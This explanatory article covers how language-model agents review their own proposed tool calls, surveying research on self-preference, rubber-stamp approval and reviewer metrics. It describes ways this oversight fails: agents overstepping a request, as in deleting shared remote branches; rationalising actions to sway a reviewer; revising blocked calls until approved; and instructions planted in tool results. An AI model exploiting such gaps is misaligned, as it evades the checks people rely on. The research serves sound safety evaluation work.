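# Self-preference and automatic approval when language-model agents review their own plans

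## What happens when an agent reviews its own proposed action

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by issuing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run an outside operation, such as running a shell command, writing to a database or sending an email. Some of these operations are hard to undo, so developers often have a person or a model review a proposed call and decide whether it may run. When the model that proposed the call also reviews it, the step is called pre-action self-review.

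Self-review is attractive because it needs neither a second model nor a human standing by. But the model may judge an action too leniently because it proposed the action itself. Or it may approve nearly every action, sound or unsound, which is rubber-stamp approval, and then the check takes time and stops almost nothing. These failures look alike from outside because both let a bad action through, and a competent reviewer with a lenient threshold can look much the same. Telling them apart requires careful definitions, and a concrete example helps.

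### One tool call through the loop

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch, in the version-control program Git, is a named line of work. Local branches sit on the developer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command that deletes them from the server. (This has happened: Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes the case from the company's incident log.)

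The harness, the ordinary software around the model, holds the command back and sends it to the reviewer along with whatever material the designers chose. The reviewer then returns a verdict. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two verdicts, ALLOW and BLOCK, each with a confidence and a short reason. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three. PASS lets the call run, REVISE sends the agent back to update its picture of the task and propose again, and ABORT blocks a revised call that still looks unsafe.

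If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the command, the branches disappear from the server, and the agent reads the output and carries on. If the reviewer blocks the call, the harness typically gives the agent the reason in place of the tool's output. The agent can then propose something else, which is also reviewed. Here, a sensible second proposal would be to delete only local branches whose work the developer has merged, or to show the developer the list and ask.

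*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of this loop, in which a single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it until a stop condition is met. The loop improves a text or program, but it has no step for deciding whether to run an operation on a server.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can judge only what the harness sends, and harnesses differ a good deal on this.

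The developer's request is the main evidence of what they wanted. "Clean up old branches" does not mention the server, so a reviewer who sees the request can notice that the deletion goes further than the developer asked. Without the request, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether anyone asked for that deletion.

The reviewer needs to see the proposed action, but its text can omit most of what matters. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for rebuilding a program. It removes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code and the project's history in another, because the instructions are in a separate file that the command reads.

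The agent's stated reasons can also influence the reviewer. Just before the call, the agent may have written that the branches are stale and that the user has implicitly approved their removal. This could be true or a rationalisation, but either way it gives the reviewer an argument for approval. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the reviewing model sees in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

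The hardest decision is whether to show the reviewer earlier tool results. The branch listing might show that a colleague committed to one of the "old" branches yesterday, which would be enough to decide the case. But an attacker can plant instructions in tool results, for instance in a web page that the agent reads, so Anthropic's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent names a particular job to cancel, this reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a reviewer that also sees no tool outputs but gets somewhat more context: the objective, the plan, the earlier calls with their arguments, the call in question and the reason an automatic audit flagged it. Wu and colleagues include shortened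 tool outputs, plus a report of what the command did in a trial run.

A model that reviews its proposal in the same conversation where it made it sees everything in that conversation by default, including its own reasons for the proposal. The alternative is a fresh context, which is a new conversation that contains the material under review but not the discussion that produced it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

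A model shows self-preference when it favours its own output more than quality warrants. For example, it might keep choosing its own cleanup plan over an equally good one from a different model. The plans need to be equal in quality because, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias*, a stronger model may pick its own answers simply because they are better.

**Does the model rate a fixed action differently when the action appears to be its own?** This comparison involves only one action. The experimenter holds the delete command constant, character for character, and changes the conversation around it. In one version the user pastes the command into a message and asks how risky it is. In another, the command stands in the model's own previous turn and the user asks the same thing. Khullar and colleagues take the difference between the ratings,

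Δ = r(presented as the model's own) − r(presented neutrally),

and speak of self-attribution bias when the shift favours the action, that is, when the model rates it as safer or more correct. Writing style cannot explain such a shift, because the text under review is identical.

How the conversation presents an action is separate from where the action came from. In on-policy review, a model reviews what it generated itself, and in off-policy review, it reviews material from another source. If an experimenter copies a command from another source into the model's turn, the review is off-policy even though the command looks like the model's own. Similarly, the model's own command can appear in a user's message with no hint of its author, and the review is still on-policy. Developers often test a reviewer on a stored set of examples, which is off-policy, while an agent that checks its own calls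 in use works on-policy. Khullar and colleagues warn that good results on the stored set may not carry over to use.

To tell whether review changes the outcome, we need to compare runs with review to runs without it. The reviewer's verdicts alone aren't enough, because an agent can get around a blocked action by using a different command to reach the same result. The reviewer might also approve a bad action that the agent would have noticed and fixed two steps later.

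Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, made that comparison by randomising. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, their harness in effect flipped a fair coin to decide between review and direct execution, and then let the agent continue. If Y is the final result of the task and h is everything on record up to that call, the effect of reviewing it is

b(h) = E[Y(review) − Y(no review) | h],

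where later calls go on facing the same coin. In a simulated customer-service benchmark, with the small model GPT-5 nano as the agent, they estimated that review raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, the effect was close to zero across all reading calls but positive for those that fetched account details. On a second benchmark, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a tool that builds timestamps added an estimated 6.9 points to the task score, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.6. For time and calculation tools as a whole the estimate was 1.8 points, and the interval included zero.

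The reviewer was a different model, GPT-6 Luna, so this result is not evidence about self-review. In the customer-service runs, the reviewer could also replace a tool call with its own version or ask the customer for more information, so the estimate mixes the value of checking with the value of getting help. The intervals also don't correct for the many groups of tools compared. The same design would work just as well with the agent's own model as the reviewer.

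Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model might prefer its own prose in a side-by-side test but give a command the same rating wherever it appears. It might rate the branch deletion 9 out of 10 for risk when a user pastes it and 7 when the model proposed it, but the harness would stop the deletion both times if it blocks everything rated above 5. A model with no self-preference can still be a useless reviewer if it cannot tell a dangerous deletion from a harmless one.

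### Measuring approval

Researchers can sort the proposals that reach a reviewer into good and bad using an independent standard, such as a test suite, a formal plan checker or careful human labelling. The following measures then describe the reviewer.

- The **approval rate** is P(approve), the share of all reviewed proposals that pass, good and bad together.
- The **false approval rate** is P(approve | bad), the share of bad proposals that pass.
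- The **false rejection rate** is P(reject | good), the share of good proposals that the reviewer blocks.
- **Discrimination** is P(approve | good) − P(approve | bad). It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, of which 970 are good and 30 are bad. Reviewer A rejects 30 calls at random, while Reviewer B rejects 27 of the bad calls and 3 good ones. Both approve 97% of the calls, but A lets through about 29 of the 30 bad calls on average, and B lets through 3.

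If both reviewers become stricter, A rejects 300 calls at random instead of 30. B lowers its tolerance for risk, which catches 2 more bad calls but blocks 200 good ones instead of 3.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | Approval rate | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rejects 30 at random | 97% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| B, rejects 27 bad and 3 good | 97% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.90 |
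| A, stricter: rejects 300 at random | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| B, stricter: rejects 29 bad and 200 good | 77% | 3% | 21% | 0.76 |

The stricter A still cannot distinguish bad calls from sound ones. It looks like an improvement if you consider only the approval rate, or only the false approval rate, since 70% is well below 97%. The stricter B catches almost every bad call, but its discrimination falls because it refuses 197 more sound calls to catch 2 more bad ones. That might be a good trade where one bad call would be a disaster. Discrimination weighs the two error rates equally by convention, and a deployment may have good reason to weigh them differently.

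The example also shows why approval rates vary little when bad calls are rare. If 3% of calls are bad, a reviewer that never blocks a good call will approve between 97% and 100% of calls, however many bad ones it catches. A reviewer that blocked 3% of calls at random would also approve 97%, so that rate alone isn't evidence that a reviewer can tell good calls from bad.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that human users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could be because nearly all the prompts were for harmless commands. In a separate study, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The false approval rate was therefore about 86%, so the testers' discrimination on such commands was at most 0.14, even if they never blocked a good one. The testers were not working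 on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic reviewer, so the figure may not apply to developers guarding real code.

Wu and colleagues found a model that behaved almost exactly like reviewer A. They built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request, files and command, but with harmless code behind the command. TS-Guard, a model trained to screen tool calls, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins, so its discrimination was zero. However, TS-Guard could not see the code that differed between the two versions.

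In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, stricter review instructions led to far fewer approvals but only a small improvement in the accuracy of the calls that ran. The reviewer was a separate model, GPT-5.1, that checked the important calls of a customer-service agent. On retail tasks, the share of reviewed calls that it passed fell from about 72% under the loosest instructions to about 28% under the strictest. The share of executed calls that were correct rose only from 83.4% to 87.7%, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 50.9% to 45.3%. These figures do not give a false approval rate, because they leave out the bad proposals that the reviewer stopped.

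Many reviewers produce a score, such as a risk rating from 0 to 10, and the harness applies a threshold to turn it into a verdict. Discrimination as defined above changes with the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good proposal gets a more favourable score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means every good proposal scores more favourably than every bad one. Khullar and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a model's ratings separate code patches that pass their tests from patches that fail.

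"False positive" has opposite meanings in two of the sources. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) uses it for an invalid plan that the model accepts. Anthropic, writing about Claude Code, uses it for a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and calls a dangerous action that the reviewer allows a "false negative". Both usages are correct, because the first test is for valid plans and the second is for danger. A reader who misses this difference will mistake a measure of lost safety for one of lost convenience.

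## Evidence that models favour their own text, and proposed causes

Researchers have mostly studied self-preference in news summaries, chat answers and translations, because they first noticed it when using language models to grade other models' output. A shell command leaves less room for style than a summary does, so the effect sizes may not carry over to tool calls. The proposed causes are more useful here because they suggest different remedies. Hiding the author might help if a model favours text that it recognises as its own, but not if the model repeats the same mistake when it reviews its work.

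### Pairwise judging and individual scoring

In pairwise judging, a judge model sees two texts and picks the better one. In individual scoring, it sees one text and grades it, for example from 1 to 5. Pre-action self-review is closer to individual scoring because the reviewer usually sees only one proposal.

Researchers often use the judge's probabilities instead of its answer. If a judge gives the answer "1" a probability of 0.6 and the answer "2" a probability of 0.2, its confidence in the first text is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Averaging the judge's confidence in its own text over many pairs gives a self-preference score. A score of 0.5 means the judge favours neither its own text nor the other text on average.

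When a model compares two texts, their order can affect its choice more than their content. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the two texts swapped places, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers therefore ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and either average the two answers or discard the pair if the answers differ.

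The judging format also affects the degree of self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked open-weight judges whether answers obeyed instructions that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas. Self-preference was significantly more severe in pairwise judging than in individual scoring. They suggest that a judge can pick out its own answer more easily when it sees another beside it. If so, pairwise experiments probably overstate the problem for a reviewer that sees one proposal at a time.

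### The first measurements

Panickssery and colleagues trace the observation of self-preference to benchmarks, mostly from 2023, in which a language model graded chatbots' answers. Two other studies that year examined it directly. Liu and colleagues studied summarisation with BERT, T5 and GPT-3.5, but these models differ so much in ability that it was hard to tell bias from a correct judgement that one summary was better. Koo and colleagues included self-preference in a set of question-answering tests and found less of it in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Panickssery and colleagues found the opposite in summarisation, so which of the two models showed more self-preference depended on the task.

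All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current agent would do. The experiments still matter because later work tests the explanations they led to.

### Recognition

A model might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested this idea with 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, each with a human-written summary. They had Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarise the articles. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which it preferred. In a separate prompt, they asked which it had written.

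Without special training, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 stayed within 0.02 of chance on both measures and both datasets. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred its own summaries on XSUM (0.58) and slightly disfavoured them on CNN/DailyMail (0.43).

GPT-4 could have favoured its own summaries because they were better. To check, the researchers collected 900 pairwise judgements from 20 people, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself. But the researchers didn't control for quality pair by pair, which they list as a limitation.

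The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a set of examples, to change how well they recognised their own text, and tested whether this changed their preference for it. Each example showed two summaries of an article, and the correct answer was the number of the summary the model had written. The training set covered 500 articles, and the researchers tested on the other 500 in each collection. The table gives the scores for GPT-3.5.

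| GPT-3.5 version | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained to pick its own XSUM summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trained to pick its own CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

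Recognition and preference rose together, roughly linearly, and the effect carried over from one dataset to the other. Llama 2's scores were less consistent. After the same training on XSUM, its recognition score on that dataset fell to 0.45.

Panickssery and colleagues made three further checks on whether recognition causes preference. The first tested whether preference might instead cause recognition, with fine-tuning improving the models' summaries and the models then picking out the better text as their own. Judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to those of the originals, which counts against this explanation. Second, the researchers trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same linear relation between recognition and preference. Third, they attached source labels to the summaries and then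 swapped them. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels did not affect Llama 2's preference on either collection.

The fine-tuning evidence is weaker than it looks because the recognition and preference prompts are almost identical, and both require "1" or "2" as the whole answer. A model fine-tuned on 500 articles to output the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes. The last row of the table is consistent with this. After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to pick the longer summary, it rarely picked its own on CNN/DailyMail, whether the question was about authorship or quality. It may have still been choosing by length.

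That objection doesn't affect the models before fine-tuning, which already tended to prefer a summary more when they were more confident that they had written it. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A common cause could also produce this correlation. For example, a model might prefer whichever summary reads better and also take it as its own. The researchers call their results initial evidence, which seems right. The label swap shows that stated authorship can change a verdict, which is close to the question of self-attribution bias, but it doesn't show that a judge works out authorship when it isn't told.

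### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it. A model would then score its own text well because it tends to write text it can easily predict.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on what came before. For a text of N tokens,

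perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, and so on. Suppose a model gives the three words "delete stale branches" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If "prune moribund branches" gets 1/8, 1/32 and 1/16, the product is 1/4096 and the perplexity is 16. The second phrase asks for the same thing in words that the model expected less. If familiarity drives its judgements, the model will rate the first phrase higher even if a person wrote it.

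Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias itself, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same message. Their metric is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, was the highest bias among the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b came next, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7b were relatively close to zero, and three weaker models (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had slightly negative values. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so many of the remaining pairs may have been close calls, where disagreeing with people is weaker evidence of bias.

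The researchers then sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first one. Most of the six judges they could test this way favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. The key test compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At similar differences in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models'. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b.

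Comparing how a judge rates its own text and equally predictable text by others can separate two explanations for self-preference, familiarity and self-recognition. If the judge still favours its own text, familiarity can't fully explain the preference. If the advantage disappears, there is no remaining preference for recognition to explain. However, a judge might use predictability as a clue to authorship, and so mistake a very predictable text by someone else for its own. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to ask the judge who wrote each text and check whether it favours predictable text that it attributes to someone else.

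The study's main gap is that the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which showed the strongest bias, or from GPT-3.5. Their explanation is therefore based on results from weaker models. They did test Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human ratings of those models' own answers. In the GPT-4 examples they examined, the model's preferences seemed to depend on style, such as whether an answer opens with a statement that it comes from a language model.

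In a more recent experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording. For *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, they had ten current models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then had the models grade the selections. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the models did differ recognisably in what they chose. But when the selections were unlabelled, and after controlling for their quality and the judges' strictness, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no overall preference for their own selections. This result fits any explanation based on wording, whether recognition or familiarity. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model will always like a choice because it would have made the same one. Because the task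 has no right answers, the experiment doesn't test whether a judge repeats factual mistakes.

### Shared error

A judge can favour its own wrong answer without any sensitivity to style or authorship. Suppose an agent assumes that a branch with no changes for three months is abandoned, and proposes to delete it. When the same model reviews the proposal, it probably makes the same assumption, and the deletion looks sensible. It would approve the deletion just as readily if another model had proposed it for the same reason. That gives us a test, which is to show the judge somebody else's proposal with the same false belief behind it. If the judge accepts both, the problem is the belief. (A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues.)

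Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, call this "shared belief", an explanation they reached after an experiment produced the opposite of the expected effect. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In these, judges that identified an answer as their own were more likely to choose it (r = 0.63).

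They first replaced two words of the judge's own reasoning with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own text less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. For Mistral-Small-24B, one of four extra judges, accuracy on these pairs rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. The other three gained about three points each. Judges comparing two other models' answers reacted much less to the same edits, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so damage to the text probably didn't cause the change.

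Mahbub and Feng take this as support for recognition. It supports familiarity about equally well, because swapping a model's own word for a synonym usually makes the text less predictable to that model.

Next, each judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Both wording-based explanations predict that this would reduce self-preference, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have told the answers apart by content and chosen the one they agreed with. The paraphrasing may also have made the rival answers worse, which would explain part of the increase.

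To weigh the influences against each other, the researchers gave the rival's correct option a justification written by the judge, and gave the judge's wrong option a justification written by the rival. The three larger models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) chose the rival's option more often, even though they had rejected it when answering the question themselves. So their own reasoning could outweigh their original answer, though these models may simply write more convincing arguments than their rivals. The two smaller models chose the rival's option less often, which made them less accurate.

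The researchers' closest test to agent actions used Python programs. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters judged pairs in which their own program was wrong and another model's was correct. After the researchers restyled the code without changing what it did, the judges' accuracy rose or stayed the same, whichever model had written the correct program. Style therefore seems to matter in code too, at least for these judges.

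All three explanations can be true of the same model. Shared error is the hardest to deal with in self-review, because changing a proposal's style or label will not correct a false belief about the branches.

### Overrating that grows with each revision

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran a draft-and-rewrite loop like the one in *Self-Refine* for up to ten rounds and tracked how far the model's scores for its own output diverged from the output's actual quality. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B, mainly on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo.

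For translation, the scale ran from 0 for a perfect text down to −25, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The first of their two statistics, bias, is the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score).

A positive value means that the model overrates its own text. The second statistic, distance skewness, measures whether the differences fall evenly around zero. If xᵢ is the difference for text i, then

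dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|,

with both sums over all pairs i and j. It is 0 when overrating and underrating mirror each other exactly, and 1 when every text is off by the same amount in the same direction. It catches cases that an average hides. In an invented example, a model overrates one text by 9 points and underrates three others by 3 points each. The bias is 0, but the distance skewness is 1/3.

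For most of the translation results, the researchers used an automatic metric in place of the true score. They also had a graduate student mark 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model (human-marked Yoruba translations) | Bias at start | Bias after 10 rounds | Distance skewness at start | Distance skewness after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
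| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so the gap grew because the models gave their own work higher scores. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human marker gave it −11. After two revisions, the translation still described rats with diabetes, and only phrases like "at this point" had changed. The human marker again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

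The same thing happened on tasks with a strict criterion. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to write a text using about 30 given words, they stopped improving after about the fifth round but overestimated their progress by a wide margin.

Some of this growth would occur without favouritism. A loop that keeps only the versions a model scores higher will collect versions that the model happened to overrate, even if its errors are random. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had a model write several translations and keep the one it scored highest. With LLaMA2-7B, bias rose from 8.75 for a single translation to 20.9 for the best of 32. Their bias statistic doesn't compare a model's scores for its own text with its scores for other authors' text, so a model that overrates everything would also appear biased. In a separate test, GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from another system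 until the models had paraphrased them. Xu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the paraphrases being worse and the models failing to detect the drop in quality.

The result matters for agents because an agent might revise a blocked tool call until its own reviewer approves it. Approval after several attempts is then weaker evidence that the call is sound than approval on the first attempt.

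### Changing self-preference inside the model

Panickssery and colleagues thought that settling the causal question would require tools for looking inside models. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs without changing its trained weights.

One study had Llama 3.1 8B judge its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles against GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) voted on which summary was better. The study counted Llama's preference for its own summary as justified when the panel agreed, and as unjustified when the panel preferred GPT-3.5's. In a third group of cases, both Llama and the panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

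As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for prompts that led to biased verdicts and for prompts that led to unbiased ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean activations (unbiased) − mean activations (biased).

The result is a steering vector, and adding a small multiple of it to the activations at the same layer pushes the model towards the unbiased kind of verdict. The researchers also built a second kind of vector by adjusting its numbers step by step until Llama became more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases of unjustified self-preference. They built both kinds once with each summary's author shown to Llama and once with it hidden. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on the panel's verdicts. The table gives the share of Llama's original choices that each method reversed.

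| Method | Unjustified self-preference reversed | Justified self-preference reversed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the panel's verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

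A perfect correction would score 100%, 0% and 0%. Three of the vectors reversed nearly all the unjustified choices, but they also reversed about half or more of the justified ones. A rule that always picks GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to those scores. They may have done little more than make Llama choose the other summary, without making it better at judging which summary is better. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many unjustified choices but did far less damage.

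The experiment shows that a fairly simple change to the activations can shift a judge's choice between its own text and a rival's. It doesn't identify what the vector represents, which could be authorship, a familiar style or just a tendency to pick one side. It also covers only one small model on one task, and the labels are less reliable for the unjustified cases, which the steering was supposed to correct. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 84.7% of the verdicts in the justified cases but only 43.8% in the unjustified ones.

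## How much self-preference remains after controls

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and Panickssery and colleagues did not control for quality within each pair of answers. Two groups did so in 2025. One used questions whose answers a program can check, and the other asked three models that had written neither answer to vote on which was better.

### Questions with checkable answers

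*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short Python programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge answered the questions, then compared its answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

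To separate deserved from undeserved preference, the researchers looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. For each judge they calculated

legitimate share = (times it chose its own correct answer) / (times it chose its own answer),

harmful rate = (times it chose its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer was the wrong one),

and averaged each figure over the seven rivals.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. The model rarely failed a problem that a rival had solved, so when it chose its own answer, that answer was nearly always correct. But in the few cases where only the rival was right, it usually chose its own answer anyway. The legitimate share and harmful rate were 84.1% and 73.5% on MMLU, and 85.1% and 62.7% on the programming tasks.

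Models that solved more of the tasks were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. However, on mathematics and MMLU the harmful rate also tended to rise with ability, so more capable models made fewer mistakes but were less likely to choose the correct alternative when they did make one.

The 86.2% figure depends on very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer against five of the rivals, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. The average weights each rival equally, even if that rival solved only a few of the problems Qwen failed. A later reproduction of the experiment had only 20 such cases with Qwen as the judge.

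### Labels from uninvolved models

No program can check which of two replies to an open-ended request is more helpful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold" label, meaning the verdict they treated as correct. None of the three was among the main models under test. The researchers took 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and a set of German-to-English translations. Their measure, the DBG score, is

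DBG = (share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer) − (share in which the panel chose it).

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models' choices would make Qwen seem slightly biased toward its own answers.

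Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

The panel's labels are only approximately right. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, since the panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and the annotators gave it 63%. But that 3-point gap is bigger than the DBG scores of several large models, which makes those scores hard to distinguish from zero.

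A high DBG score doesn't require any favouritism either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) includes a formula that makes this clear:

bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − k).

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, h is the average probability the judge gives its own answer when it is worse, and k is the same probability when it is better. Suppose a weak model's answers are better only 10% of the time, and it judges by tossing a coin. Its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40 points. Now suppose a strong model's answers are better 90% of the time, and it gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when it is better and 0.8 when it is worse. Its bias is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 3.5 points. The weak model has a much higher measured bias even though it has no preference for its own text.

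This also helps explain why the two 2025 studies seem to disagree about the size of self-preference. The DBG score covers all pairs, while the harmful rate covers only pairs where the model's own answer is worse, which are few for a strong model.

### Substituting another model's wrong answer

The harmful rate has a similar weakness. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. It will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it would choose any other wrong answer about as often.

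The researchers behind *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* test for this with what they call an evaluator quality baseline. Let s(x, A, B) be the probability that the judge gives to answer A over answer B on question x, averaged over both orders. Self-preference on inferior answers is

ILSP = E[s(x, own, rival) | own answer is worse],

where ILSP stands for illegitimate self-preference. It is the h in the formula above. For each of these questions, the researchers find another model whose answer was also worse than the rival's. They put that answer in place of the judge's own, keep the rival's answer, and ask the judge to choose again. The difference is

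excess = E[s(x, own, rival) − s(x, substitute, rival)].

If several models gave inferior answers, they average over the substitutes. A paired t-test then checks whether the excess is greater than zero.

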